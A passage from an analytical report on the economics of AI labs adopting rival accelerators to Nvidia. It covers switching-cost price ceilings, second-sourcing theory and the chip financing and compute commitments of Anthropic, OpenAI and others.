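Nvidia's own customers run into the same problem when Nvidia changes its rack. Its next design, Kyber, puts 144 chips in one cabinet and runs on 800-volt direct current, which a hall wired for Oberon can't supply without new equipment. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028 (reported by The News International). According to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, the cause was trouble with a large circuit board inside the rack, and Nvidia had dropped a temporary alternative after customers objected. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes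 that Huang didn't address the Kyber delay. A customer that had designed a hall for Kyber in 2027 would have to change its plans even if it bought only from Nvidia.

An owner can delay its choice of chips by leaving room for the widest rack, bringing spare power and cooling liquid to every row, and fitting the last stretch of pipe and cable only after it has chosen. If this added 5% to the $14 billion that a one-gigawatt site costs without its computing hardware, the extra would be $700 million. If the site's output is worth $10 billion a year, as in the earlier example about scarce power, a refit that keeps it idle for one month would cost more, about $830 million in lost output. The owner has to plan for this flexibility early, because it must settle the floor plan and the main pipes before construction starts.

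Smaller buyers can sometimes avoid the problem. In May 2026 AMD introduced the MI350P, a card that fits ordinary air-cooled servers and is enough for a company running a modest model. Amazon's Trainium4 will be able to use Nvidia's NVLink connections, so one cluster could contain both companies' chips. That might make it easier to switch between them, but Amazon's customers would depend on Nvidia for the connections.

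### A calendar for a lab that decides in January 2027

The longer a second chip takes to bring into use, the better the Nvidia chips it must compete with. Suppose Nvidia's hardware does 40% more work per dollar each year. A custom chip that takes 32 months must then do about 2.5 times as much work per dollar as today's Nvidia hardware to match the Nvidia chips on sale when it arrives. A rented chip that arrives in eight months needs to do only about 1.25 times as much.

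The dates below are based on the lead times above and Huang's promised schedule of Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. The fixed costs are for a large lab and exclude the chips it uses in production.

| Route | First chips to test | Large-scale use | Fixed cost | Nvidia generation at large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from a cloud | January to March 2027 | September 2027 to July 2028 | About $110 million | Vera Rubin or Rubin Ultra |
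| Order from AMD | May 2027 to February 2028 | January to July 2028 | $110 million to $210 million | Rubin Ultra, with Feynman due the same year |
| Design a chip | July 2028 to January 2030 | January 2029 to January 2031 | $500 million to $1 billion | Feynman or its successor |

The lab can rent AMD's GPUs in January while it negotiates an order. It can then finish most of the porting before its own racks arrive, and it can still cancel the order if the results are poor.

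## When a threat to switch is believed

A lab that rents AMD's GPUs while it negotiates an order can also take its test results to Nvidia and ask for a better deal. Nvidia gains nothing from conceding to a lab that would stay anyway, so it will concede only if it thinks the lab would be better off leaving.

### The highest price a lab will accept

Suppose a lab needs the computing capacity of V Nvidia chips. If it stays with Nvidia, it pays P1 for each chip and c1 to power and house that chip over its life, so its total cost is V × (P1 + c1).

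If the lab leaves Nvidia, it pays P2 to buy and c2 to run each rival chip, which does r times as much work as an Nvidia chip. If r is 0.8, the lab needs 1.25 rival chips to replace each Nvidia chip. It also pays a one-time switching cost, F, so its total cost is (V ÷ r) × (P2 + c2) + F.

Setting the two totals equal and dividing by V gives P*, the most Nvidia can charge per chip before leaving becomes cheaper:

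P* = (P2 + c2)/r − c1 + F/V

As an illustration, let the rival's chip cost $20,000, let either chip cost $10,000 to run, and let r be 0.8 and F $500 million. Then (P2 + c2)/r is $37,500, and subtracting c1 leaves $27,500 for a lab of any size. The rest of the ceiling is F divided by the number of chips the lab would replace:

| Nvidia chips replaced | F per chip | Nvidia's highest price |
|---|---|---|
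| 5,000 | $100,000 | $127,500 |
| 20,000 | $25,000 | $52,500 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $32,500 |
| 200,000 | $2,500 | $30,000 |
| 1 million | $500 | $28,000 |

Nvidia charges about $30,000 for its best accelerators. At that price, a lab that would replace fewer than 200,000 chips loses money by switching, so Nvidia can ignore its threat. Few labs could earn $127,500 from a chip, the price in the top row, so a lab of that size would give up on buying chips before it switched.

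A switching cost F of $500 million is on the high side. The earlier estimate for a large lab was about $109 million, but it left out the cost of delaying a new model. With an F of $109 million, the ceiling for 100,000 chips falls to about $28,600 a chip. A small lab that only serves models with open-source software might spend $2.6 million on switching, which adds $520 a chip even if it replaces only 5,000. So a small lab's threat to switch can be believable if it has written little code for Nvidia's chips.

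### What makes leaving worthwhile

For a large buyer, r matters more than F. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the ceiling for 100,000 chips rises by about $5,400, which is more than F adds. Porting work affects both numbers. Meta's engineers got one model to run 1.5 times as fast on AMD's chips as its direct port did. A lab that stopped at the direct port would have an r of 0.53 instead of 0.8 and face a ceiling of $51,250. The same chip can also have a different r at each lab, because their models suit different hardware.

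Anthropic's case for TPUs looks stronger than the one in the illustration. *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), puts the price of the 400,000 TPUs that Anthropic was buying outright at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. Nvidia says it can earn about $25 billion from a gigawatt of Blackwell systems, which is about $52,000 per GPU at 2,090 watts each. Running costs, estimated earlier at $8 billion per gigawatt, add nearly $17,000 per GPU, and the same per TPU if it uses as much power. A TPU then breaks even if it does about 60% as much work as the GPU.

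Patel and colleagues reached a similar answer by another method. Chips rarely reach the top speed on their specification sheets, and as a rule of thumb, Nvidia's reach about 30% of it in training. They estimate that the TPUs Anthropic rents need to reach only 19% of their top speed to match Nvidia's GB300 on cost, and that Anthropic could probably reach 40%. The 40% is their judgment about a customer with unusually good engineers, and a newcomer might not get close.

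A later benchmark, by SemiAnalysis in 2026, was less favourable to the TPU, which did less work than Nvidia's GPUs in most settings. But in one comparison, at the same speed for each user, the TPU's total cost was about 34% lower than the B300's and 19% lower than the older B200's. To match a total cost 34% lower, Nvidia would have to cut its price by more than 34%, because it can't cut the customer's power bill. For example, if a chip costs $30,000 to buy and $10,000 to run, Nvidia would have to cut the price by about 45%.

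Leaving also requires the rival to have chips to sell. Suppose the lab needs 100,000 chips but the rival can replace only 20,000. The lab still has to port all its important software, so F is spread over only those chips and the ceiling is $52,500. TPUs are the strongest alternative for the largest labs, but Patel thinks only about ten customers outside Google could use them well, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025).

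A lab that leaves only partly may also worry about the chips it still needs from Nvidia. If it expects Nvidia to punish it by delivering the other 80,000 three months late, and each chip would have earned it $10,000 a year, the delay would cost $200 million, or another $10,000 for each chip it moved. That would raise the ceiling to $62,500. Huang says Nvidia doesn't allocate chips this way. But Patel and colleagues expected more neoclouds to face a hard choice between hosting TPUs and securing Nvidia's Rubin systems. They named seven, including CoreWeave and Nebius, that have Nvidia as an investor, which gives them a strong incentive to avoid its rivals' products. A cloud that expects a penalty will act on that expectation even if Nvidia would never impose one.

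The lab also has to make its threat before it signs. If it has already promised to take 70,000 of next year's 100,000 chips, it can move only 30,000, and the ceiling rises to about $44,200. Large labs sign for capacity a year or more ahead, and porting takes months, so a lab that starts testing AMD's chips when its Nvidia contract comes up for renewal has probably started too late for that round.

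The calculation changes most once the lab has paid to port its software. It can't recover F by staying with Nvidia, so F drops out of the formula and only the upkeep of the second version remains. At the $28 million a year estimated earlier, upkeep is $280 a chip for a lab replacing 100,000 chips, and the ceiling falls from $32,500 to about $27,800. Nvidia's $30,000 price, which was below the ceiling before the port, is now above it. If Nvidia cut its price to the new ceiling, the lab would save about $220 million on each purchase of 100,000 chips and recover its $500 million after three purchases. If Nvidia refused, the lab could switch and save the same amount.

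Spending the money also makes the threat more believable. Only the lab knows its real r and F, and any lab can claim that a rival's chip suits its models well. Nvidia can't verify that claim from a presentation, but a model already serving users on TPUs is much harder to fake.

### What economists have proved

Most of the economic theory of second sources comes from the 1980s and deals with weapons. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government buying a new weapon in two stages. The developer makes the first batch under contract, and its costs fall with practice. A second firm then bids against it for the rest. Only the developer knows its own costs, and the government could instead buy a different weapon that costs more.

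A simplified example shows how the option of buying a different weapon can lower the price. Suppose a missile costs its developer either $10 million or $20 million, with equal odds, and an older missile would do the job for $22 million. If the government pays whatever cost the developer reports, the developer always reports $20 million. If the government instead buys the older missile whenever the developer reports $20 million, a developer with low costs gains nothing by lying. The average price falls from $20 million to $16 million, although half the time the government pays $2 million more than the new missile would have cost.

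Such a policy is hard to keep, because once the developer reports $20 million, the government would save money by breaking its word. Anton and Yao work out the contracts that cost the government least. Under those contracts, the government can credibly halt production and switch to the more expensive alternative when the developer reveals high costs. They assume that the buyer can set the terms before production begins and that another firm can make the developer's own design, which no firm can do with Nvidia's chips.

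AMD's GPU is more like the older missile than like the second firm's copy, but near substitutes can hold prices down too. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses note that formal contests between different weapons are very rare. Price pressure more often comes through the budget, because a military service that finds one system too expensive buys fewer of it and more of another.

A buyer can also use a possible entrant's costs to judge those of its current supplier. *Managing Supplier Switching* (Demski, Sappington and Spiller, 1987) finds that, in this situation, replacing the current supplier can be the best policy even when the entrant costs more. AMD and Nvidia buy from the same chip and memory makers, so AMD's price gives labs some information about Nvidia's costs. But labs have little need for it because Nvidia publishes its gross margin, and most of the hidden costs in this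 market are the buyer's.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) explains why a monopolist might want a competitor. Customers have to spend money to start using the monopolist's product. Once they have, the monopolist can raise the price, and customers who expect this may never start.

Suppose a chip does $40,000 of work a year, the lab buys new chips each year for two years, and there is a one-time setup cost of $15,000 a chip. In the second year the seller can charge the full $40,000, but an introductory discount can still persuade the lab to start, as long as the first year's price is $25,000 or less. If setup costs $50,000 a chip, even free chips in the first year wouldn't be enough. But if the lab knows that a competitor will sell the same chip for $10,000 in the second year, it will pay up to $20,000 in the first. The seller is better off inviting the competitor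 than selling nothing. Farrell and Gallini find that inviting a competitor helps the seller when setup costs are large, while a seller facing small ones can typically earn as much without promising future competition.

Intel's early licences reassured customers who hadn't yet committed to its processors. Nvidia has no similar reason to license a copy of its GPU, since most labs have already built their software around it. AMD, Google and Amazon still have to persuade customers to pay a setup cost, so a lab can ask them for promises about later prices before it ports its software.

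Riordan and Sappington find that in many cases expected welfare is lower with a second source than with a single producer. Welfare includes the supplier's profit as well as the buyer's savings, so the result doesn't mean that the buyer always loses. A second source can do harm by weakening the first supplier's incentive to invest. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* compares the buyer's gain from keeping a second option open with the lower future profit that the current supplier expects. A supplier that expects to lose a lab's business may build less capacity, and during a shortage the missing capacity would outweigh the benefit of a second source.

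Splitting orders has mixed results in theory too. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* models two rounds of buying in which firms learn by producing and pay to enter, and finds that a split lowers the expected cost in some cases. According to the theory cited in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, two firms that share an order have strong incentives to collude unless they are unsure of each other's costs. Quiet collusion is probably harder between accelerator makers than between two makers of the same missile part, because the accelerator makers' designs and software differ so much.

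There is some evidence that a real second source lowers the first supplier's price. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988), a Virginia Tech study, examined five parts of the Sidewinder missile. After a second maker arrived, the first cut its prices faster, and the newcomer was competitive at once. But the later Virginia Tech study of four missile programmes found that dual sourcing lost money in all of them. A price cut is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs to get, which is why the formula includes F.

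### Why labs wait for one another

Most of these models have a single buyer, often a government. *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2026) also has one buyer and shows when it will pay for a second supplier. If entry is cheap, several suppliers enter without help. If entry costs a little more, the buyer subsidises two suppliers, because bargaining with only one sometimes breaks down. The buyer may also pay for a second supplier that is wasteful overall, to get some of the first one's profit. If entry is very expensive, only one supplier enters.

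Because Nvidia has many buyers, each can hope that another will pay to get a rival started. Suppose five labs each buy 100,000 Nvidia chips, and a working rival would make Nvidia cut its price by $4,000 per chip for everyone. Each lab would save $400 million, for a total of $2 billion. If getting the rival's software and first production going costs $1 billion, the labs should fund it together, but none would do so alone. A lab buying 250,000 chips would only break even if it funded the rival alone, and it would still prefer that someone else paid.

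Anthropic's work on Trainium can help its competitors, because Amazon can use the improvements for its other cloud customers, including rival labs, as 钛媒体 points out. A lab can keep some of the benefit by keeping its code private, and Patel doesn't expect Anthropic to publish its TPU software, according to TBPN Digest. That protects Anthropic but leaves the TPU harder for everyone else to use. Nvidia, by contrast, benefits from code that its customers share. By the same account, Chinese companies such as ByteDance make about 40% of the open-source contributions around CUDA, which helps Nvidia sell chips to those companies' competitors.

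Private concessions give labs less reason to wait for another lab to switch first. If Nvidia cuts its price only for labs that can leave, a lab that waits gets no discount. A rival can also offer the first lab to switch a low price, early deliveries or shares, so that lab may get its best discount from the rival. Patel and colleagues expected Google to give Anthropic unusually good terms because Anthropic orders so many TPUs and gives useful advice about the chips and software. They estimated that Anthropic rents each TPU for $1.60 an hour, at the low end of the prices they had heard.

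### Anthropic's spreadsheet

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic was little more than a year old, and it asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for a discount on GPUs. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who ran its computing, brought a spreadsheet meant to show that Google's TPUs delivered more computing per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs. The *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose tells the story in his book *The AGI Chronicles*, which he excerpted in September 2026.

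Huang reportedly called him a "bean counter". *Anthropic CEO called Jensen Huang 'kind of Trump-like' during heated dinner* (Freedman, 2026) covers the same excerpt. Nvidia denied the remark but not the rest of the account, and Anthropic didn't get the price it wanted.

Nvidia probably refused because Anthropic's order was small and other customers might have asked for the same discount. The rush for AI chips hadn't started, so a shortage can't explain the refusal. At today's prices, suppose a lab wants 5,000 chips for $27,000 each instead of $30,000, and each chip costs $7,500 to make. Keeping the lab as a customer is worth $97.5 million to Nvidia, but if the same discount spread to a million other chips, Nvidia would lose $3 billion. Even a 4% chance of that would make refusing the better choice.

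Anthropic's threat to switch turned out to be real. It announced a partnership with Google's cloud in February 2023 and one with Amazon that September. By the time Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the lab could train its best models without Nvidia's chips. A comparison on paper had won Anthropic nothing. Its ability to switch may have led to the investment, but there are other possible causes, including Huang's regret at having missed Anthropic's early funding.

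### OpenAI's 30% saving

The most quoted evidence that a threat can work is Patel and colleagues' claim that OpenAI saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before it had installed any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30% on Nvidia* described this as a negotiated discount. But Patel and colleagues think Nvidia invests in the leading labs instead of cutting its prices, because price cuts would lower its gross margin and frighten investors. They calculate the 30% by counting Nvidia's investment as a reduction in the cost of the chips.

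A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the lab installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or $10 billion a gigawatt. A gigawatt of those systems costs $25 billion to $40 billion, depending on the generation, so the investment equals 25% to 40% of the price.

However, OpenAI had to give up shares for the money. If Nvidia paid what any other investor would have paid, OpenAI got financing but no discount. If Nvidia overpaid by 20%, about $1.7 billion of each $10 billion was a gift, equal to a discount of 5% to 6% on $30 billion of hardware. A saving of about 30% would require the shares to be nearly worthless, which OpenAI's other investors clearly don't believe. By April 2026, Nvidia's reported investment was at most $30 billion, well short of the $100 billion.

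It is also unclear whether TPUs caused the investment. Nvidia had its own reasons to finance a customer that would spend the money on its chips. TBPN Digest adds that Meta couldn't get a similar deal because of its size and public listing, which was one reason it was considering TPUs. (The digest also mistakenly describes OpenAI as investing in Nvidia, rather than the reverse.) If Patel is right about Meta, an investment is useful mainly to labs that need cash, and a company that can pay for its own chips has to bargain over the price.

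### Nvidia's gross margin

If rivals had forced Nvidia to cut its prices broadly, its gross margin should have fallen. Google began delivering TPUs to outside data centres and AMD shipped its first complete racks in the year after October 2025. Nvidia still reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter that ended in July 2026 and 74.8% for the next, compared with 73.4% for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

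Gross margin is a poor test for private deals, though. Suppose Nvidia cut prices by 30% for a customer that accounts for a tenth of its sales. For every $100 it used to collect, it would now collect $97. Its production costs would still be $25, so its gross margin would fall from 75% to 74.2%. A change in the mix of products could easily cause a fall that small. An investment in a customer doesn't affect gross margin at all, because it doesn't reduce revenue. The figures do rule out a 30% cut for everyone, which would have lowered the margin to about 64%.

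Either rising costs or falling prices could produce the drop in margin to 71–72% that Nvidia forecasts for January 2027. For the margin to reach 71.5%, production costs would have to rise by about 14% with prices unchanged, or prices would have to fall by about 12% with costs unchanged.

The evidence points to costs. Nvidia blamed memory, and by the earlier estimate a 20% rise in memory prices alone would take more than three points off its margin. Shilov also reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. The strongest evidence is that some of Nvidia's biggest customers would pay over 15% more for servers in many cases, as people familiar with the matter said in August, according to Advisor Perspectives. A seller under pressure to cut prices doesn't usually raise them. New products can also have lower margins at first, and Vera Rubin had just started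 shipping.

Rival chips use the same expensive memory, so rising memory costs weaken labs' threats to switch too. If the price of the rival chip in the illustration rises 15%, from $20,000 to $23,000, Nvidia's price ceiling rises by $3,750. Nvidia could then raise its price by more than 10% without making any lab more likely to leave.

Competition from the TPU and Trainium may have kept Nvidia's prices from rising further. Nobody can observe what Nvidia would have charged without them, so a steady margin is only weak evidence that competition had no effect.

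### What a threat can win when chips are scarce

The formula gives the price at which a lab wants to leave, but Nvidia won't necessarily lower its price to keep the lab. For now, Nvidia would lose almost nothing by letting one lab go, because it has more orders than it can fill and could sell that lab's chips to another buyer at the same price. Parekh (2026), in *'Hope Against Hope' in AI*, puts Nvidia's backlog at $2.5 trillion, more than three times the revenue it might earn next year if it meets its growth forecast.

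A threat to switch is less believable in a shortage, because the rival may be sold out too. A lab that can get AMD's chips will often buy them in addition to Nvidia's, and Nvidia knows this. That probably explains why Anthropic still rents hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs even though it has a strong case for TPUs on cost.

Even so, Nvidia has a reason to keep labs from porting their software. Once a lab has spent F, the most it will pay Nvidia is lower on every later purchase, including those it makes after the shortage ends. Nvidia might therefore offer the lab earlier delivery now. This costs Nvidia less than a discount because it sells the same number of chips at the same price, and another customer waits. If a chip earns its owner $10,000 a year, getting it six months sooner is worth $5,000, about as much as a 17% discount on a $30,000 chip.

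An earlier place in the queue is worth bargaining over only if Nvidia charges less than some buyers would pay, and Huang has said that it doesn't sell to the highest bidder. In November 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, said that Huang may have reserved GPUs for small start-ups when he could have sold them for more. IBTimes UK's *Shopify CEO Admits No Insider Knowledge Yet Claims Jensen Huang Leaves Profits* (2026) notes that Lütke had the story second-hand and couldn't confirm it. If the story is true, Nvidia sometimes chooses who gets chips, which contradicts Huang's claim that it fills orders as they arrive.

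The other concession Nvidia can make without cutting its price is to invest in the lab. It can invest in one lab, and other customers can't easily demand the same terms. It also has plenty of cash. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, nearly as much as it had reportedly invested in OpenAI by April.

Nvidia expects the shortage to last until at least January 2028. A lab that wants a lower price should therefore bargain over chips for 2028 and later, while manufacturers still have time to build capacity for a rival. For chips due in 2027, the lab will probably do better to ask for earlier delivery.

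## How contracts have brought second suppliers in

The US Air Force had to pay to develop a rival to Pratt's engine, whereas AI labs have mostly persuaded their new suppliers to finance them. AMD has offered shares, Broadcom has offered credit, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which buys their chips. In return, the labs promise very large orders. The contracts also determine who loses money if a chip arrives late, runs slowly or turns out not to be needed.

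### Shares for purchases

On 5 October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in blocks by buying AMD GPUs, on terms set out in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator. It earns the first block once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of its MI450 series, and the full 160 million only if its purchases reach six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also pass a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last block.

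Even then, OpenAI must meet certain technical and commercial conditions before it can take the shares. AMD has kept those conditions and the size of each block of shares secret. OpenAI describes the conditions as milestones that it has to achieve itself, so some may well concern getting its models to run properly on AMD's chips. If so, the shares are partly payment to OpenAI for porting its models.

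Meta got almost the same terms in February 2026. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists the same number of shares, one-cent price, six gigawatts and $600 target. Each buyer is bound to take only its first gigawatt, so only 2 of the 12 gigawatts announced are binding. This matters because manufacturers add capacity only for firm orders.

In late November 2026, AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta would each have been worth about $72.6 billion if fully vested, according to Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*. That implies a share price of about $454, which was still too low for the last block of shares to vest.

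If AMD's racks hold 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, as in the earlier estimate, and cost $5.25 million each, a gigawatt costs about $26 billion. If the shares vest in six equal blocks, OpenAI receives about $12 billion of stock per gigawatt at November's price. This reduces the cost per accelerator, including its share of the rack, from about $73,000 to about $39,000. The blocks may not be equal, and OpenAI may pay less than the published rack price, but the discount is still far larger than the few hundred million dollars a lab might spend on porting.

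The warrants' tax terms treat them as a sales discount. AMD's other shareholders pay for that discount, because the new shares reduce their stake in the company. They may not mind, since the warrants pay out in full only if AMD sells 12 gigawatts of GPUs and its share price reaches $600.

A discount paid in shares shrinks when AMD does badly, which is also when the buyer is most likely to be having trouble with AMD's chips. At $150 a share, the same block would be worth $4 billion instead of $12 billion, and it might not vest at all.

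If AMD delivers late, OpenAI gets its shares later and has less time to earn the rest, because AMD cancels whatever OpenAI hasn't earned by October 2030. If the chips are slow or OpenAI doesn't need them, it is still committed to the first gigawatt, but it can decline the other five and give up the shares that go with them. AMD would then lose the orders it had hoped for and any capacity it had reserved to fill them. AMD hasn't published the purchase agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it owes OpenAI compensation for delays or poor performance, as engine makers owed the Air Force under their warranties.

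OpenAI doesn't have to buy the GPUs directly, because the warrant also counts purchases through approved third parties. In November 2026 it agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years from TensorWave, one of the smaller clouds that run AMD's chips, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). If AMD has approved TensorWave, OpenAI could earn shares on GPUs that TensorWave buys, though it would have to pay TensorWave rent.

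In AMD's 2-gigawatt deal with Anthropic, the supplier instead gets shares in its customer, in return for investing up to $5 billion. AMD will also use Claude to speed up work on its ROCm software, so Anthropic provides some of the help that software needs (Constantin, 2026, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*). At the same price per gigawatt, the 2 gigawatts would cost about $52 billion, and AMD's investment would cover at most a tenth of that.

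### Credit from the supplier

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion so that Anthropic can lease TPUs. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent for the equipment every quarter, and instead of paying in cash, Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. Anthropic cannot draw any of the loan as cash, so it can use the loan only for Broadcom's equipment.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the contracts Anthropic filed set interest on the notes at 9% a year, or 13% during what the agreement calls a breach period. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it, so the interest compounds. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years at 9%, and to about $1.9 billion at 13%.

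Broadcom may also be able to take shares instead of repayment, because the notes can convert into Anthropic stock. The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic has committed to a five-year TPU lease, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

At the end of September 2026 Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had little reason to borrow at 9%. The notes look more like insurance against a year when revenue falls short and the lease payments are still due. But Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make much of the lease payable at once and also limit its use of the $42 billion to cover the payments. The credit might then be unavailable in the kind of crisis it seems designed for. Anthropic has also had to deposit cash in a restricted account for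 Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more.

Broadcom also helps outside lenders to finance the chips. The banks and investment firms set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one set of assets:

1. The vehicle borrows money and buys the accelerators.
2. It leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips or leases them to someone else.
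5. If that doesn't raise enough, Broadcom makes up the difference for the lenders it has promised to protect.

If Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle still owed protected lenders $6 billion, and the chips sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $2 billion.

Forkast describes a $35 billion deal of this kind that closed in June 2026. The vehicle bought TPUs from Google, and Broadcom backed most of the debt, about $29 billion according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Lenders of another $4.6 billion had no such protection. Semafor reported that some lenders declined to take part because Anthropic wouldn't show them detailed accounts. Four financial firms announced a $63 billion deal on 26 October, for equipment that starts arriving in 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026) says Broadcom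 will support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the first-lien debt, the loans that the vehicle repays first.

A rival's chips are harder to resell than Nvidia's if a borrower fails. Guarantees like Broadcom's partly make up for this, and a lab that wants to lease a less common chip will probably need a similar guarantee from its supplier.

If the TPUs arrive late, the vehicle has less to lease out and Anthropic has to find computing elsewhere. If Anthropic's software runs slowly on them, or its customers want less than it expected, Anthropic still owes the rent. The lenders and Broadcom lose money only if Anthropic can't pay. Broadcom could then lose its largest expected customer and the money it has lent and guaranteed, all at the same time.

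### Long commitments and joint engineering

Amazon and Google bring in cash, but most of the money in their deals with Anthropic goes in the other direction. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more. Anthropic's amended prospectus turns its ten-year promise of more than $100 billion into a minimum, which Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets beside those for Google and Microsoft:

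| Cloud | Minimum | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | No general right reported; it pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft commits a breach, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |

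These are take-or-pay commitments. Google's and Amazon's include a true-up, so Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less than the minimum. If it used only $80 billion of Amazon's services, it would owe another $30 billion.

Microsoft's own computing runs mostly on Nvidia's chips, so that contract mainly gives Anthropic another cloud. Google's and Amazon's contracts support second sources of chips. Amazon says its deal covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, the right to buy later generations, and tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Google's minimum comes from a hosting deal signed in March 2026 and amended several times since. In the last week of October alone, the figure in the prospectus rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to Rijo.

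Amazon and Google got more than money from Anthropic, which wrote code for Amazon's Trainium chips and found a compiler fault on Google's TPUs. Joint work also makes the minimum commitment less risky for Anthropic, because a lab that has a say in a chip's design is less likely to end up paying for one that doesn't suit its models.

Suppliers are paid only as they deliver capacity, so a late chip delays payment. Amazon has a further reason to deliver on time. According to Cape Fear Advisors, part of Amazon's funding for Anthropic is a credit line that opens as Amazon meets its delivery milestones, so Anthropic can borrow more as its bill grows. The line closes in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026.

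But Anthropic loses too when capacity is late, because its customers won't wait. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than similar capacity under its long-term ones. That spending was one of the two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million.

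A slow chip costs Anthropic more than it costs the supplier. If Trainium did 20% less work than expected, Anthropic would need 25% more capacity for the same job, which would add $2.75 billion to its $11 billion a year. Anthropic could wait for the next Trainium and spend more of its commitment on that, but it couldn't move the money to Google.

Anthropic pays even if it doesn't need the chips, but Amazon and Google still take some risk. By the earlier estimate, 5 gigawatts of data centres would typically cost about $220 billion, and Anthropic has guaranteed Amazon half of that. Amazon's own chips should make its sites cheaper, but Amazon still needs Anthropic to spend more than the minimum or someone else to take the capacity.

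Anthropic's first computing agreement with SpaceX was more flexible. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. At any time, Anthropic was therefore committed to paying only about $4 billion, but it was also guaranteed only three months of computing. Broadcom and Amazon would be unlikely to build chips for a lab on those terms.

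### What Anthropic owes in total

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments range from about $390 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they count different companies and years.

| Reported total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $389.9 billion, Kahn | Four suppliers: Google ($114.5 billion at the time), Amazon ($110.0 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) |
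| $542–567 billion, Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus $125–150 billion estimated for more computing in 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion, Kahn | $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus leases on chips |
| About $800 billion, Mowshowitz and Downing | Rounded readings of the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion, Rijo | All purchases and leases in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion, EconoTimes | The same, in the amendment of 10 November |

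The two smallest totals leave out the chip leases. Forlini includes a large estimate for later TPUs, which the prospectus keeps separate because the amount isn't fixed. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) seems to include it in its upper figure, which is exactly the sum of $475 billion, the $125.2 billion TPU lease and $150 billion for later TPUs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and Downing are closer to the company's own total. It was still missing from the October version.

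The later amendments give the total, but it isn't all equally firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. Some suppliers, for instance, still have to find financing, a site or a permit. The prospectus also expects another $150–175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, including the later TPUs. Three totals are therefore defensible:

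- about $682 billion is firm;
- $895.4 billion is signed;
- $1.05–1.07 trillion is what Anthropic expects to pay if everything goes ahead.

The $276.2 billion minimum for the three clouds is 31% of the signed total. Adding the TPU lease and the SpaceX deals brings the sum to about $522 billion, if SpaceX's full amount counts. Most of the remaining $374 billion must be for smaller clouds and for data centres that Anthropic plans to lease, with payments running to 2045.

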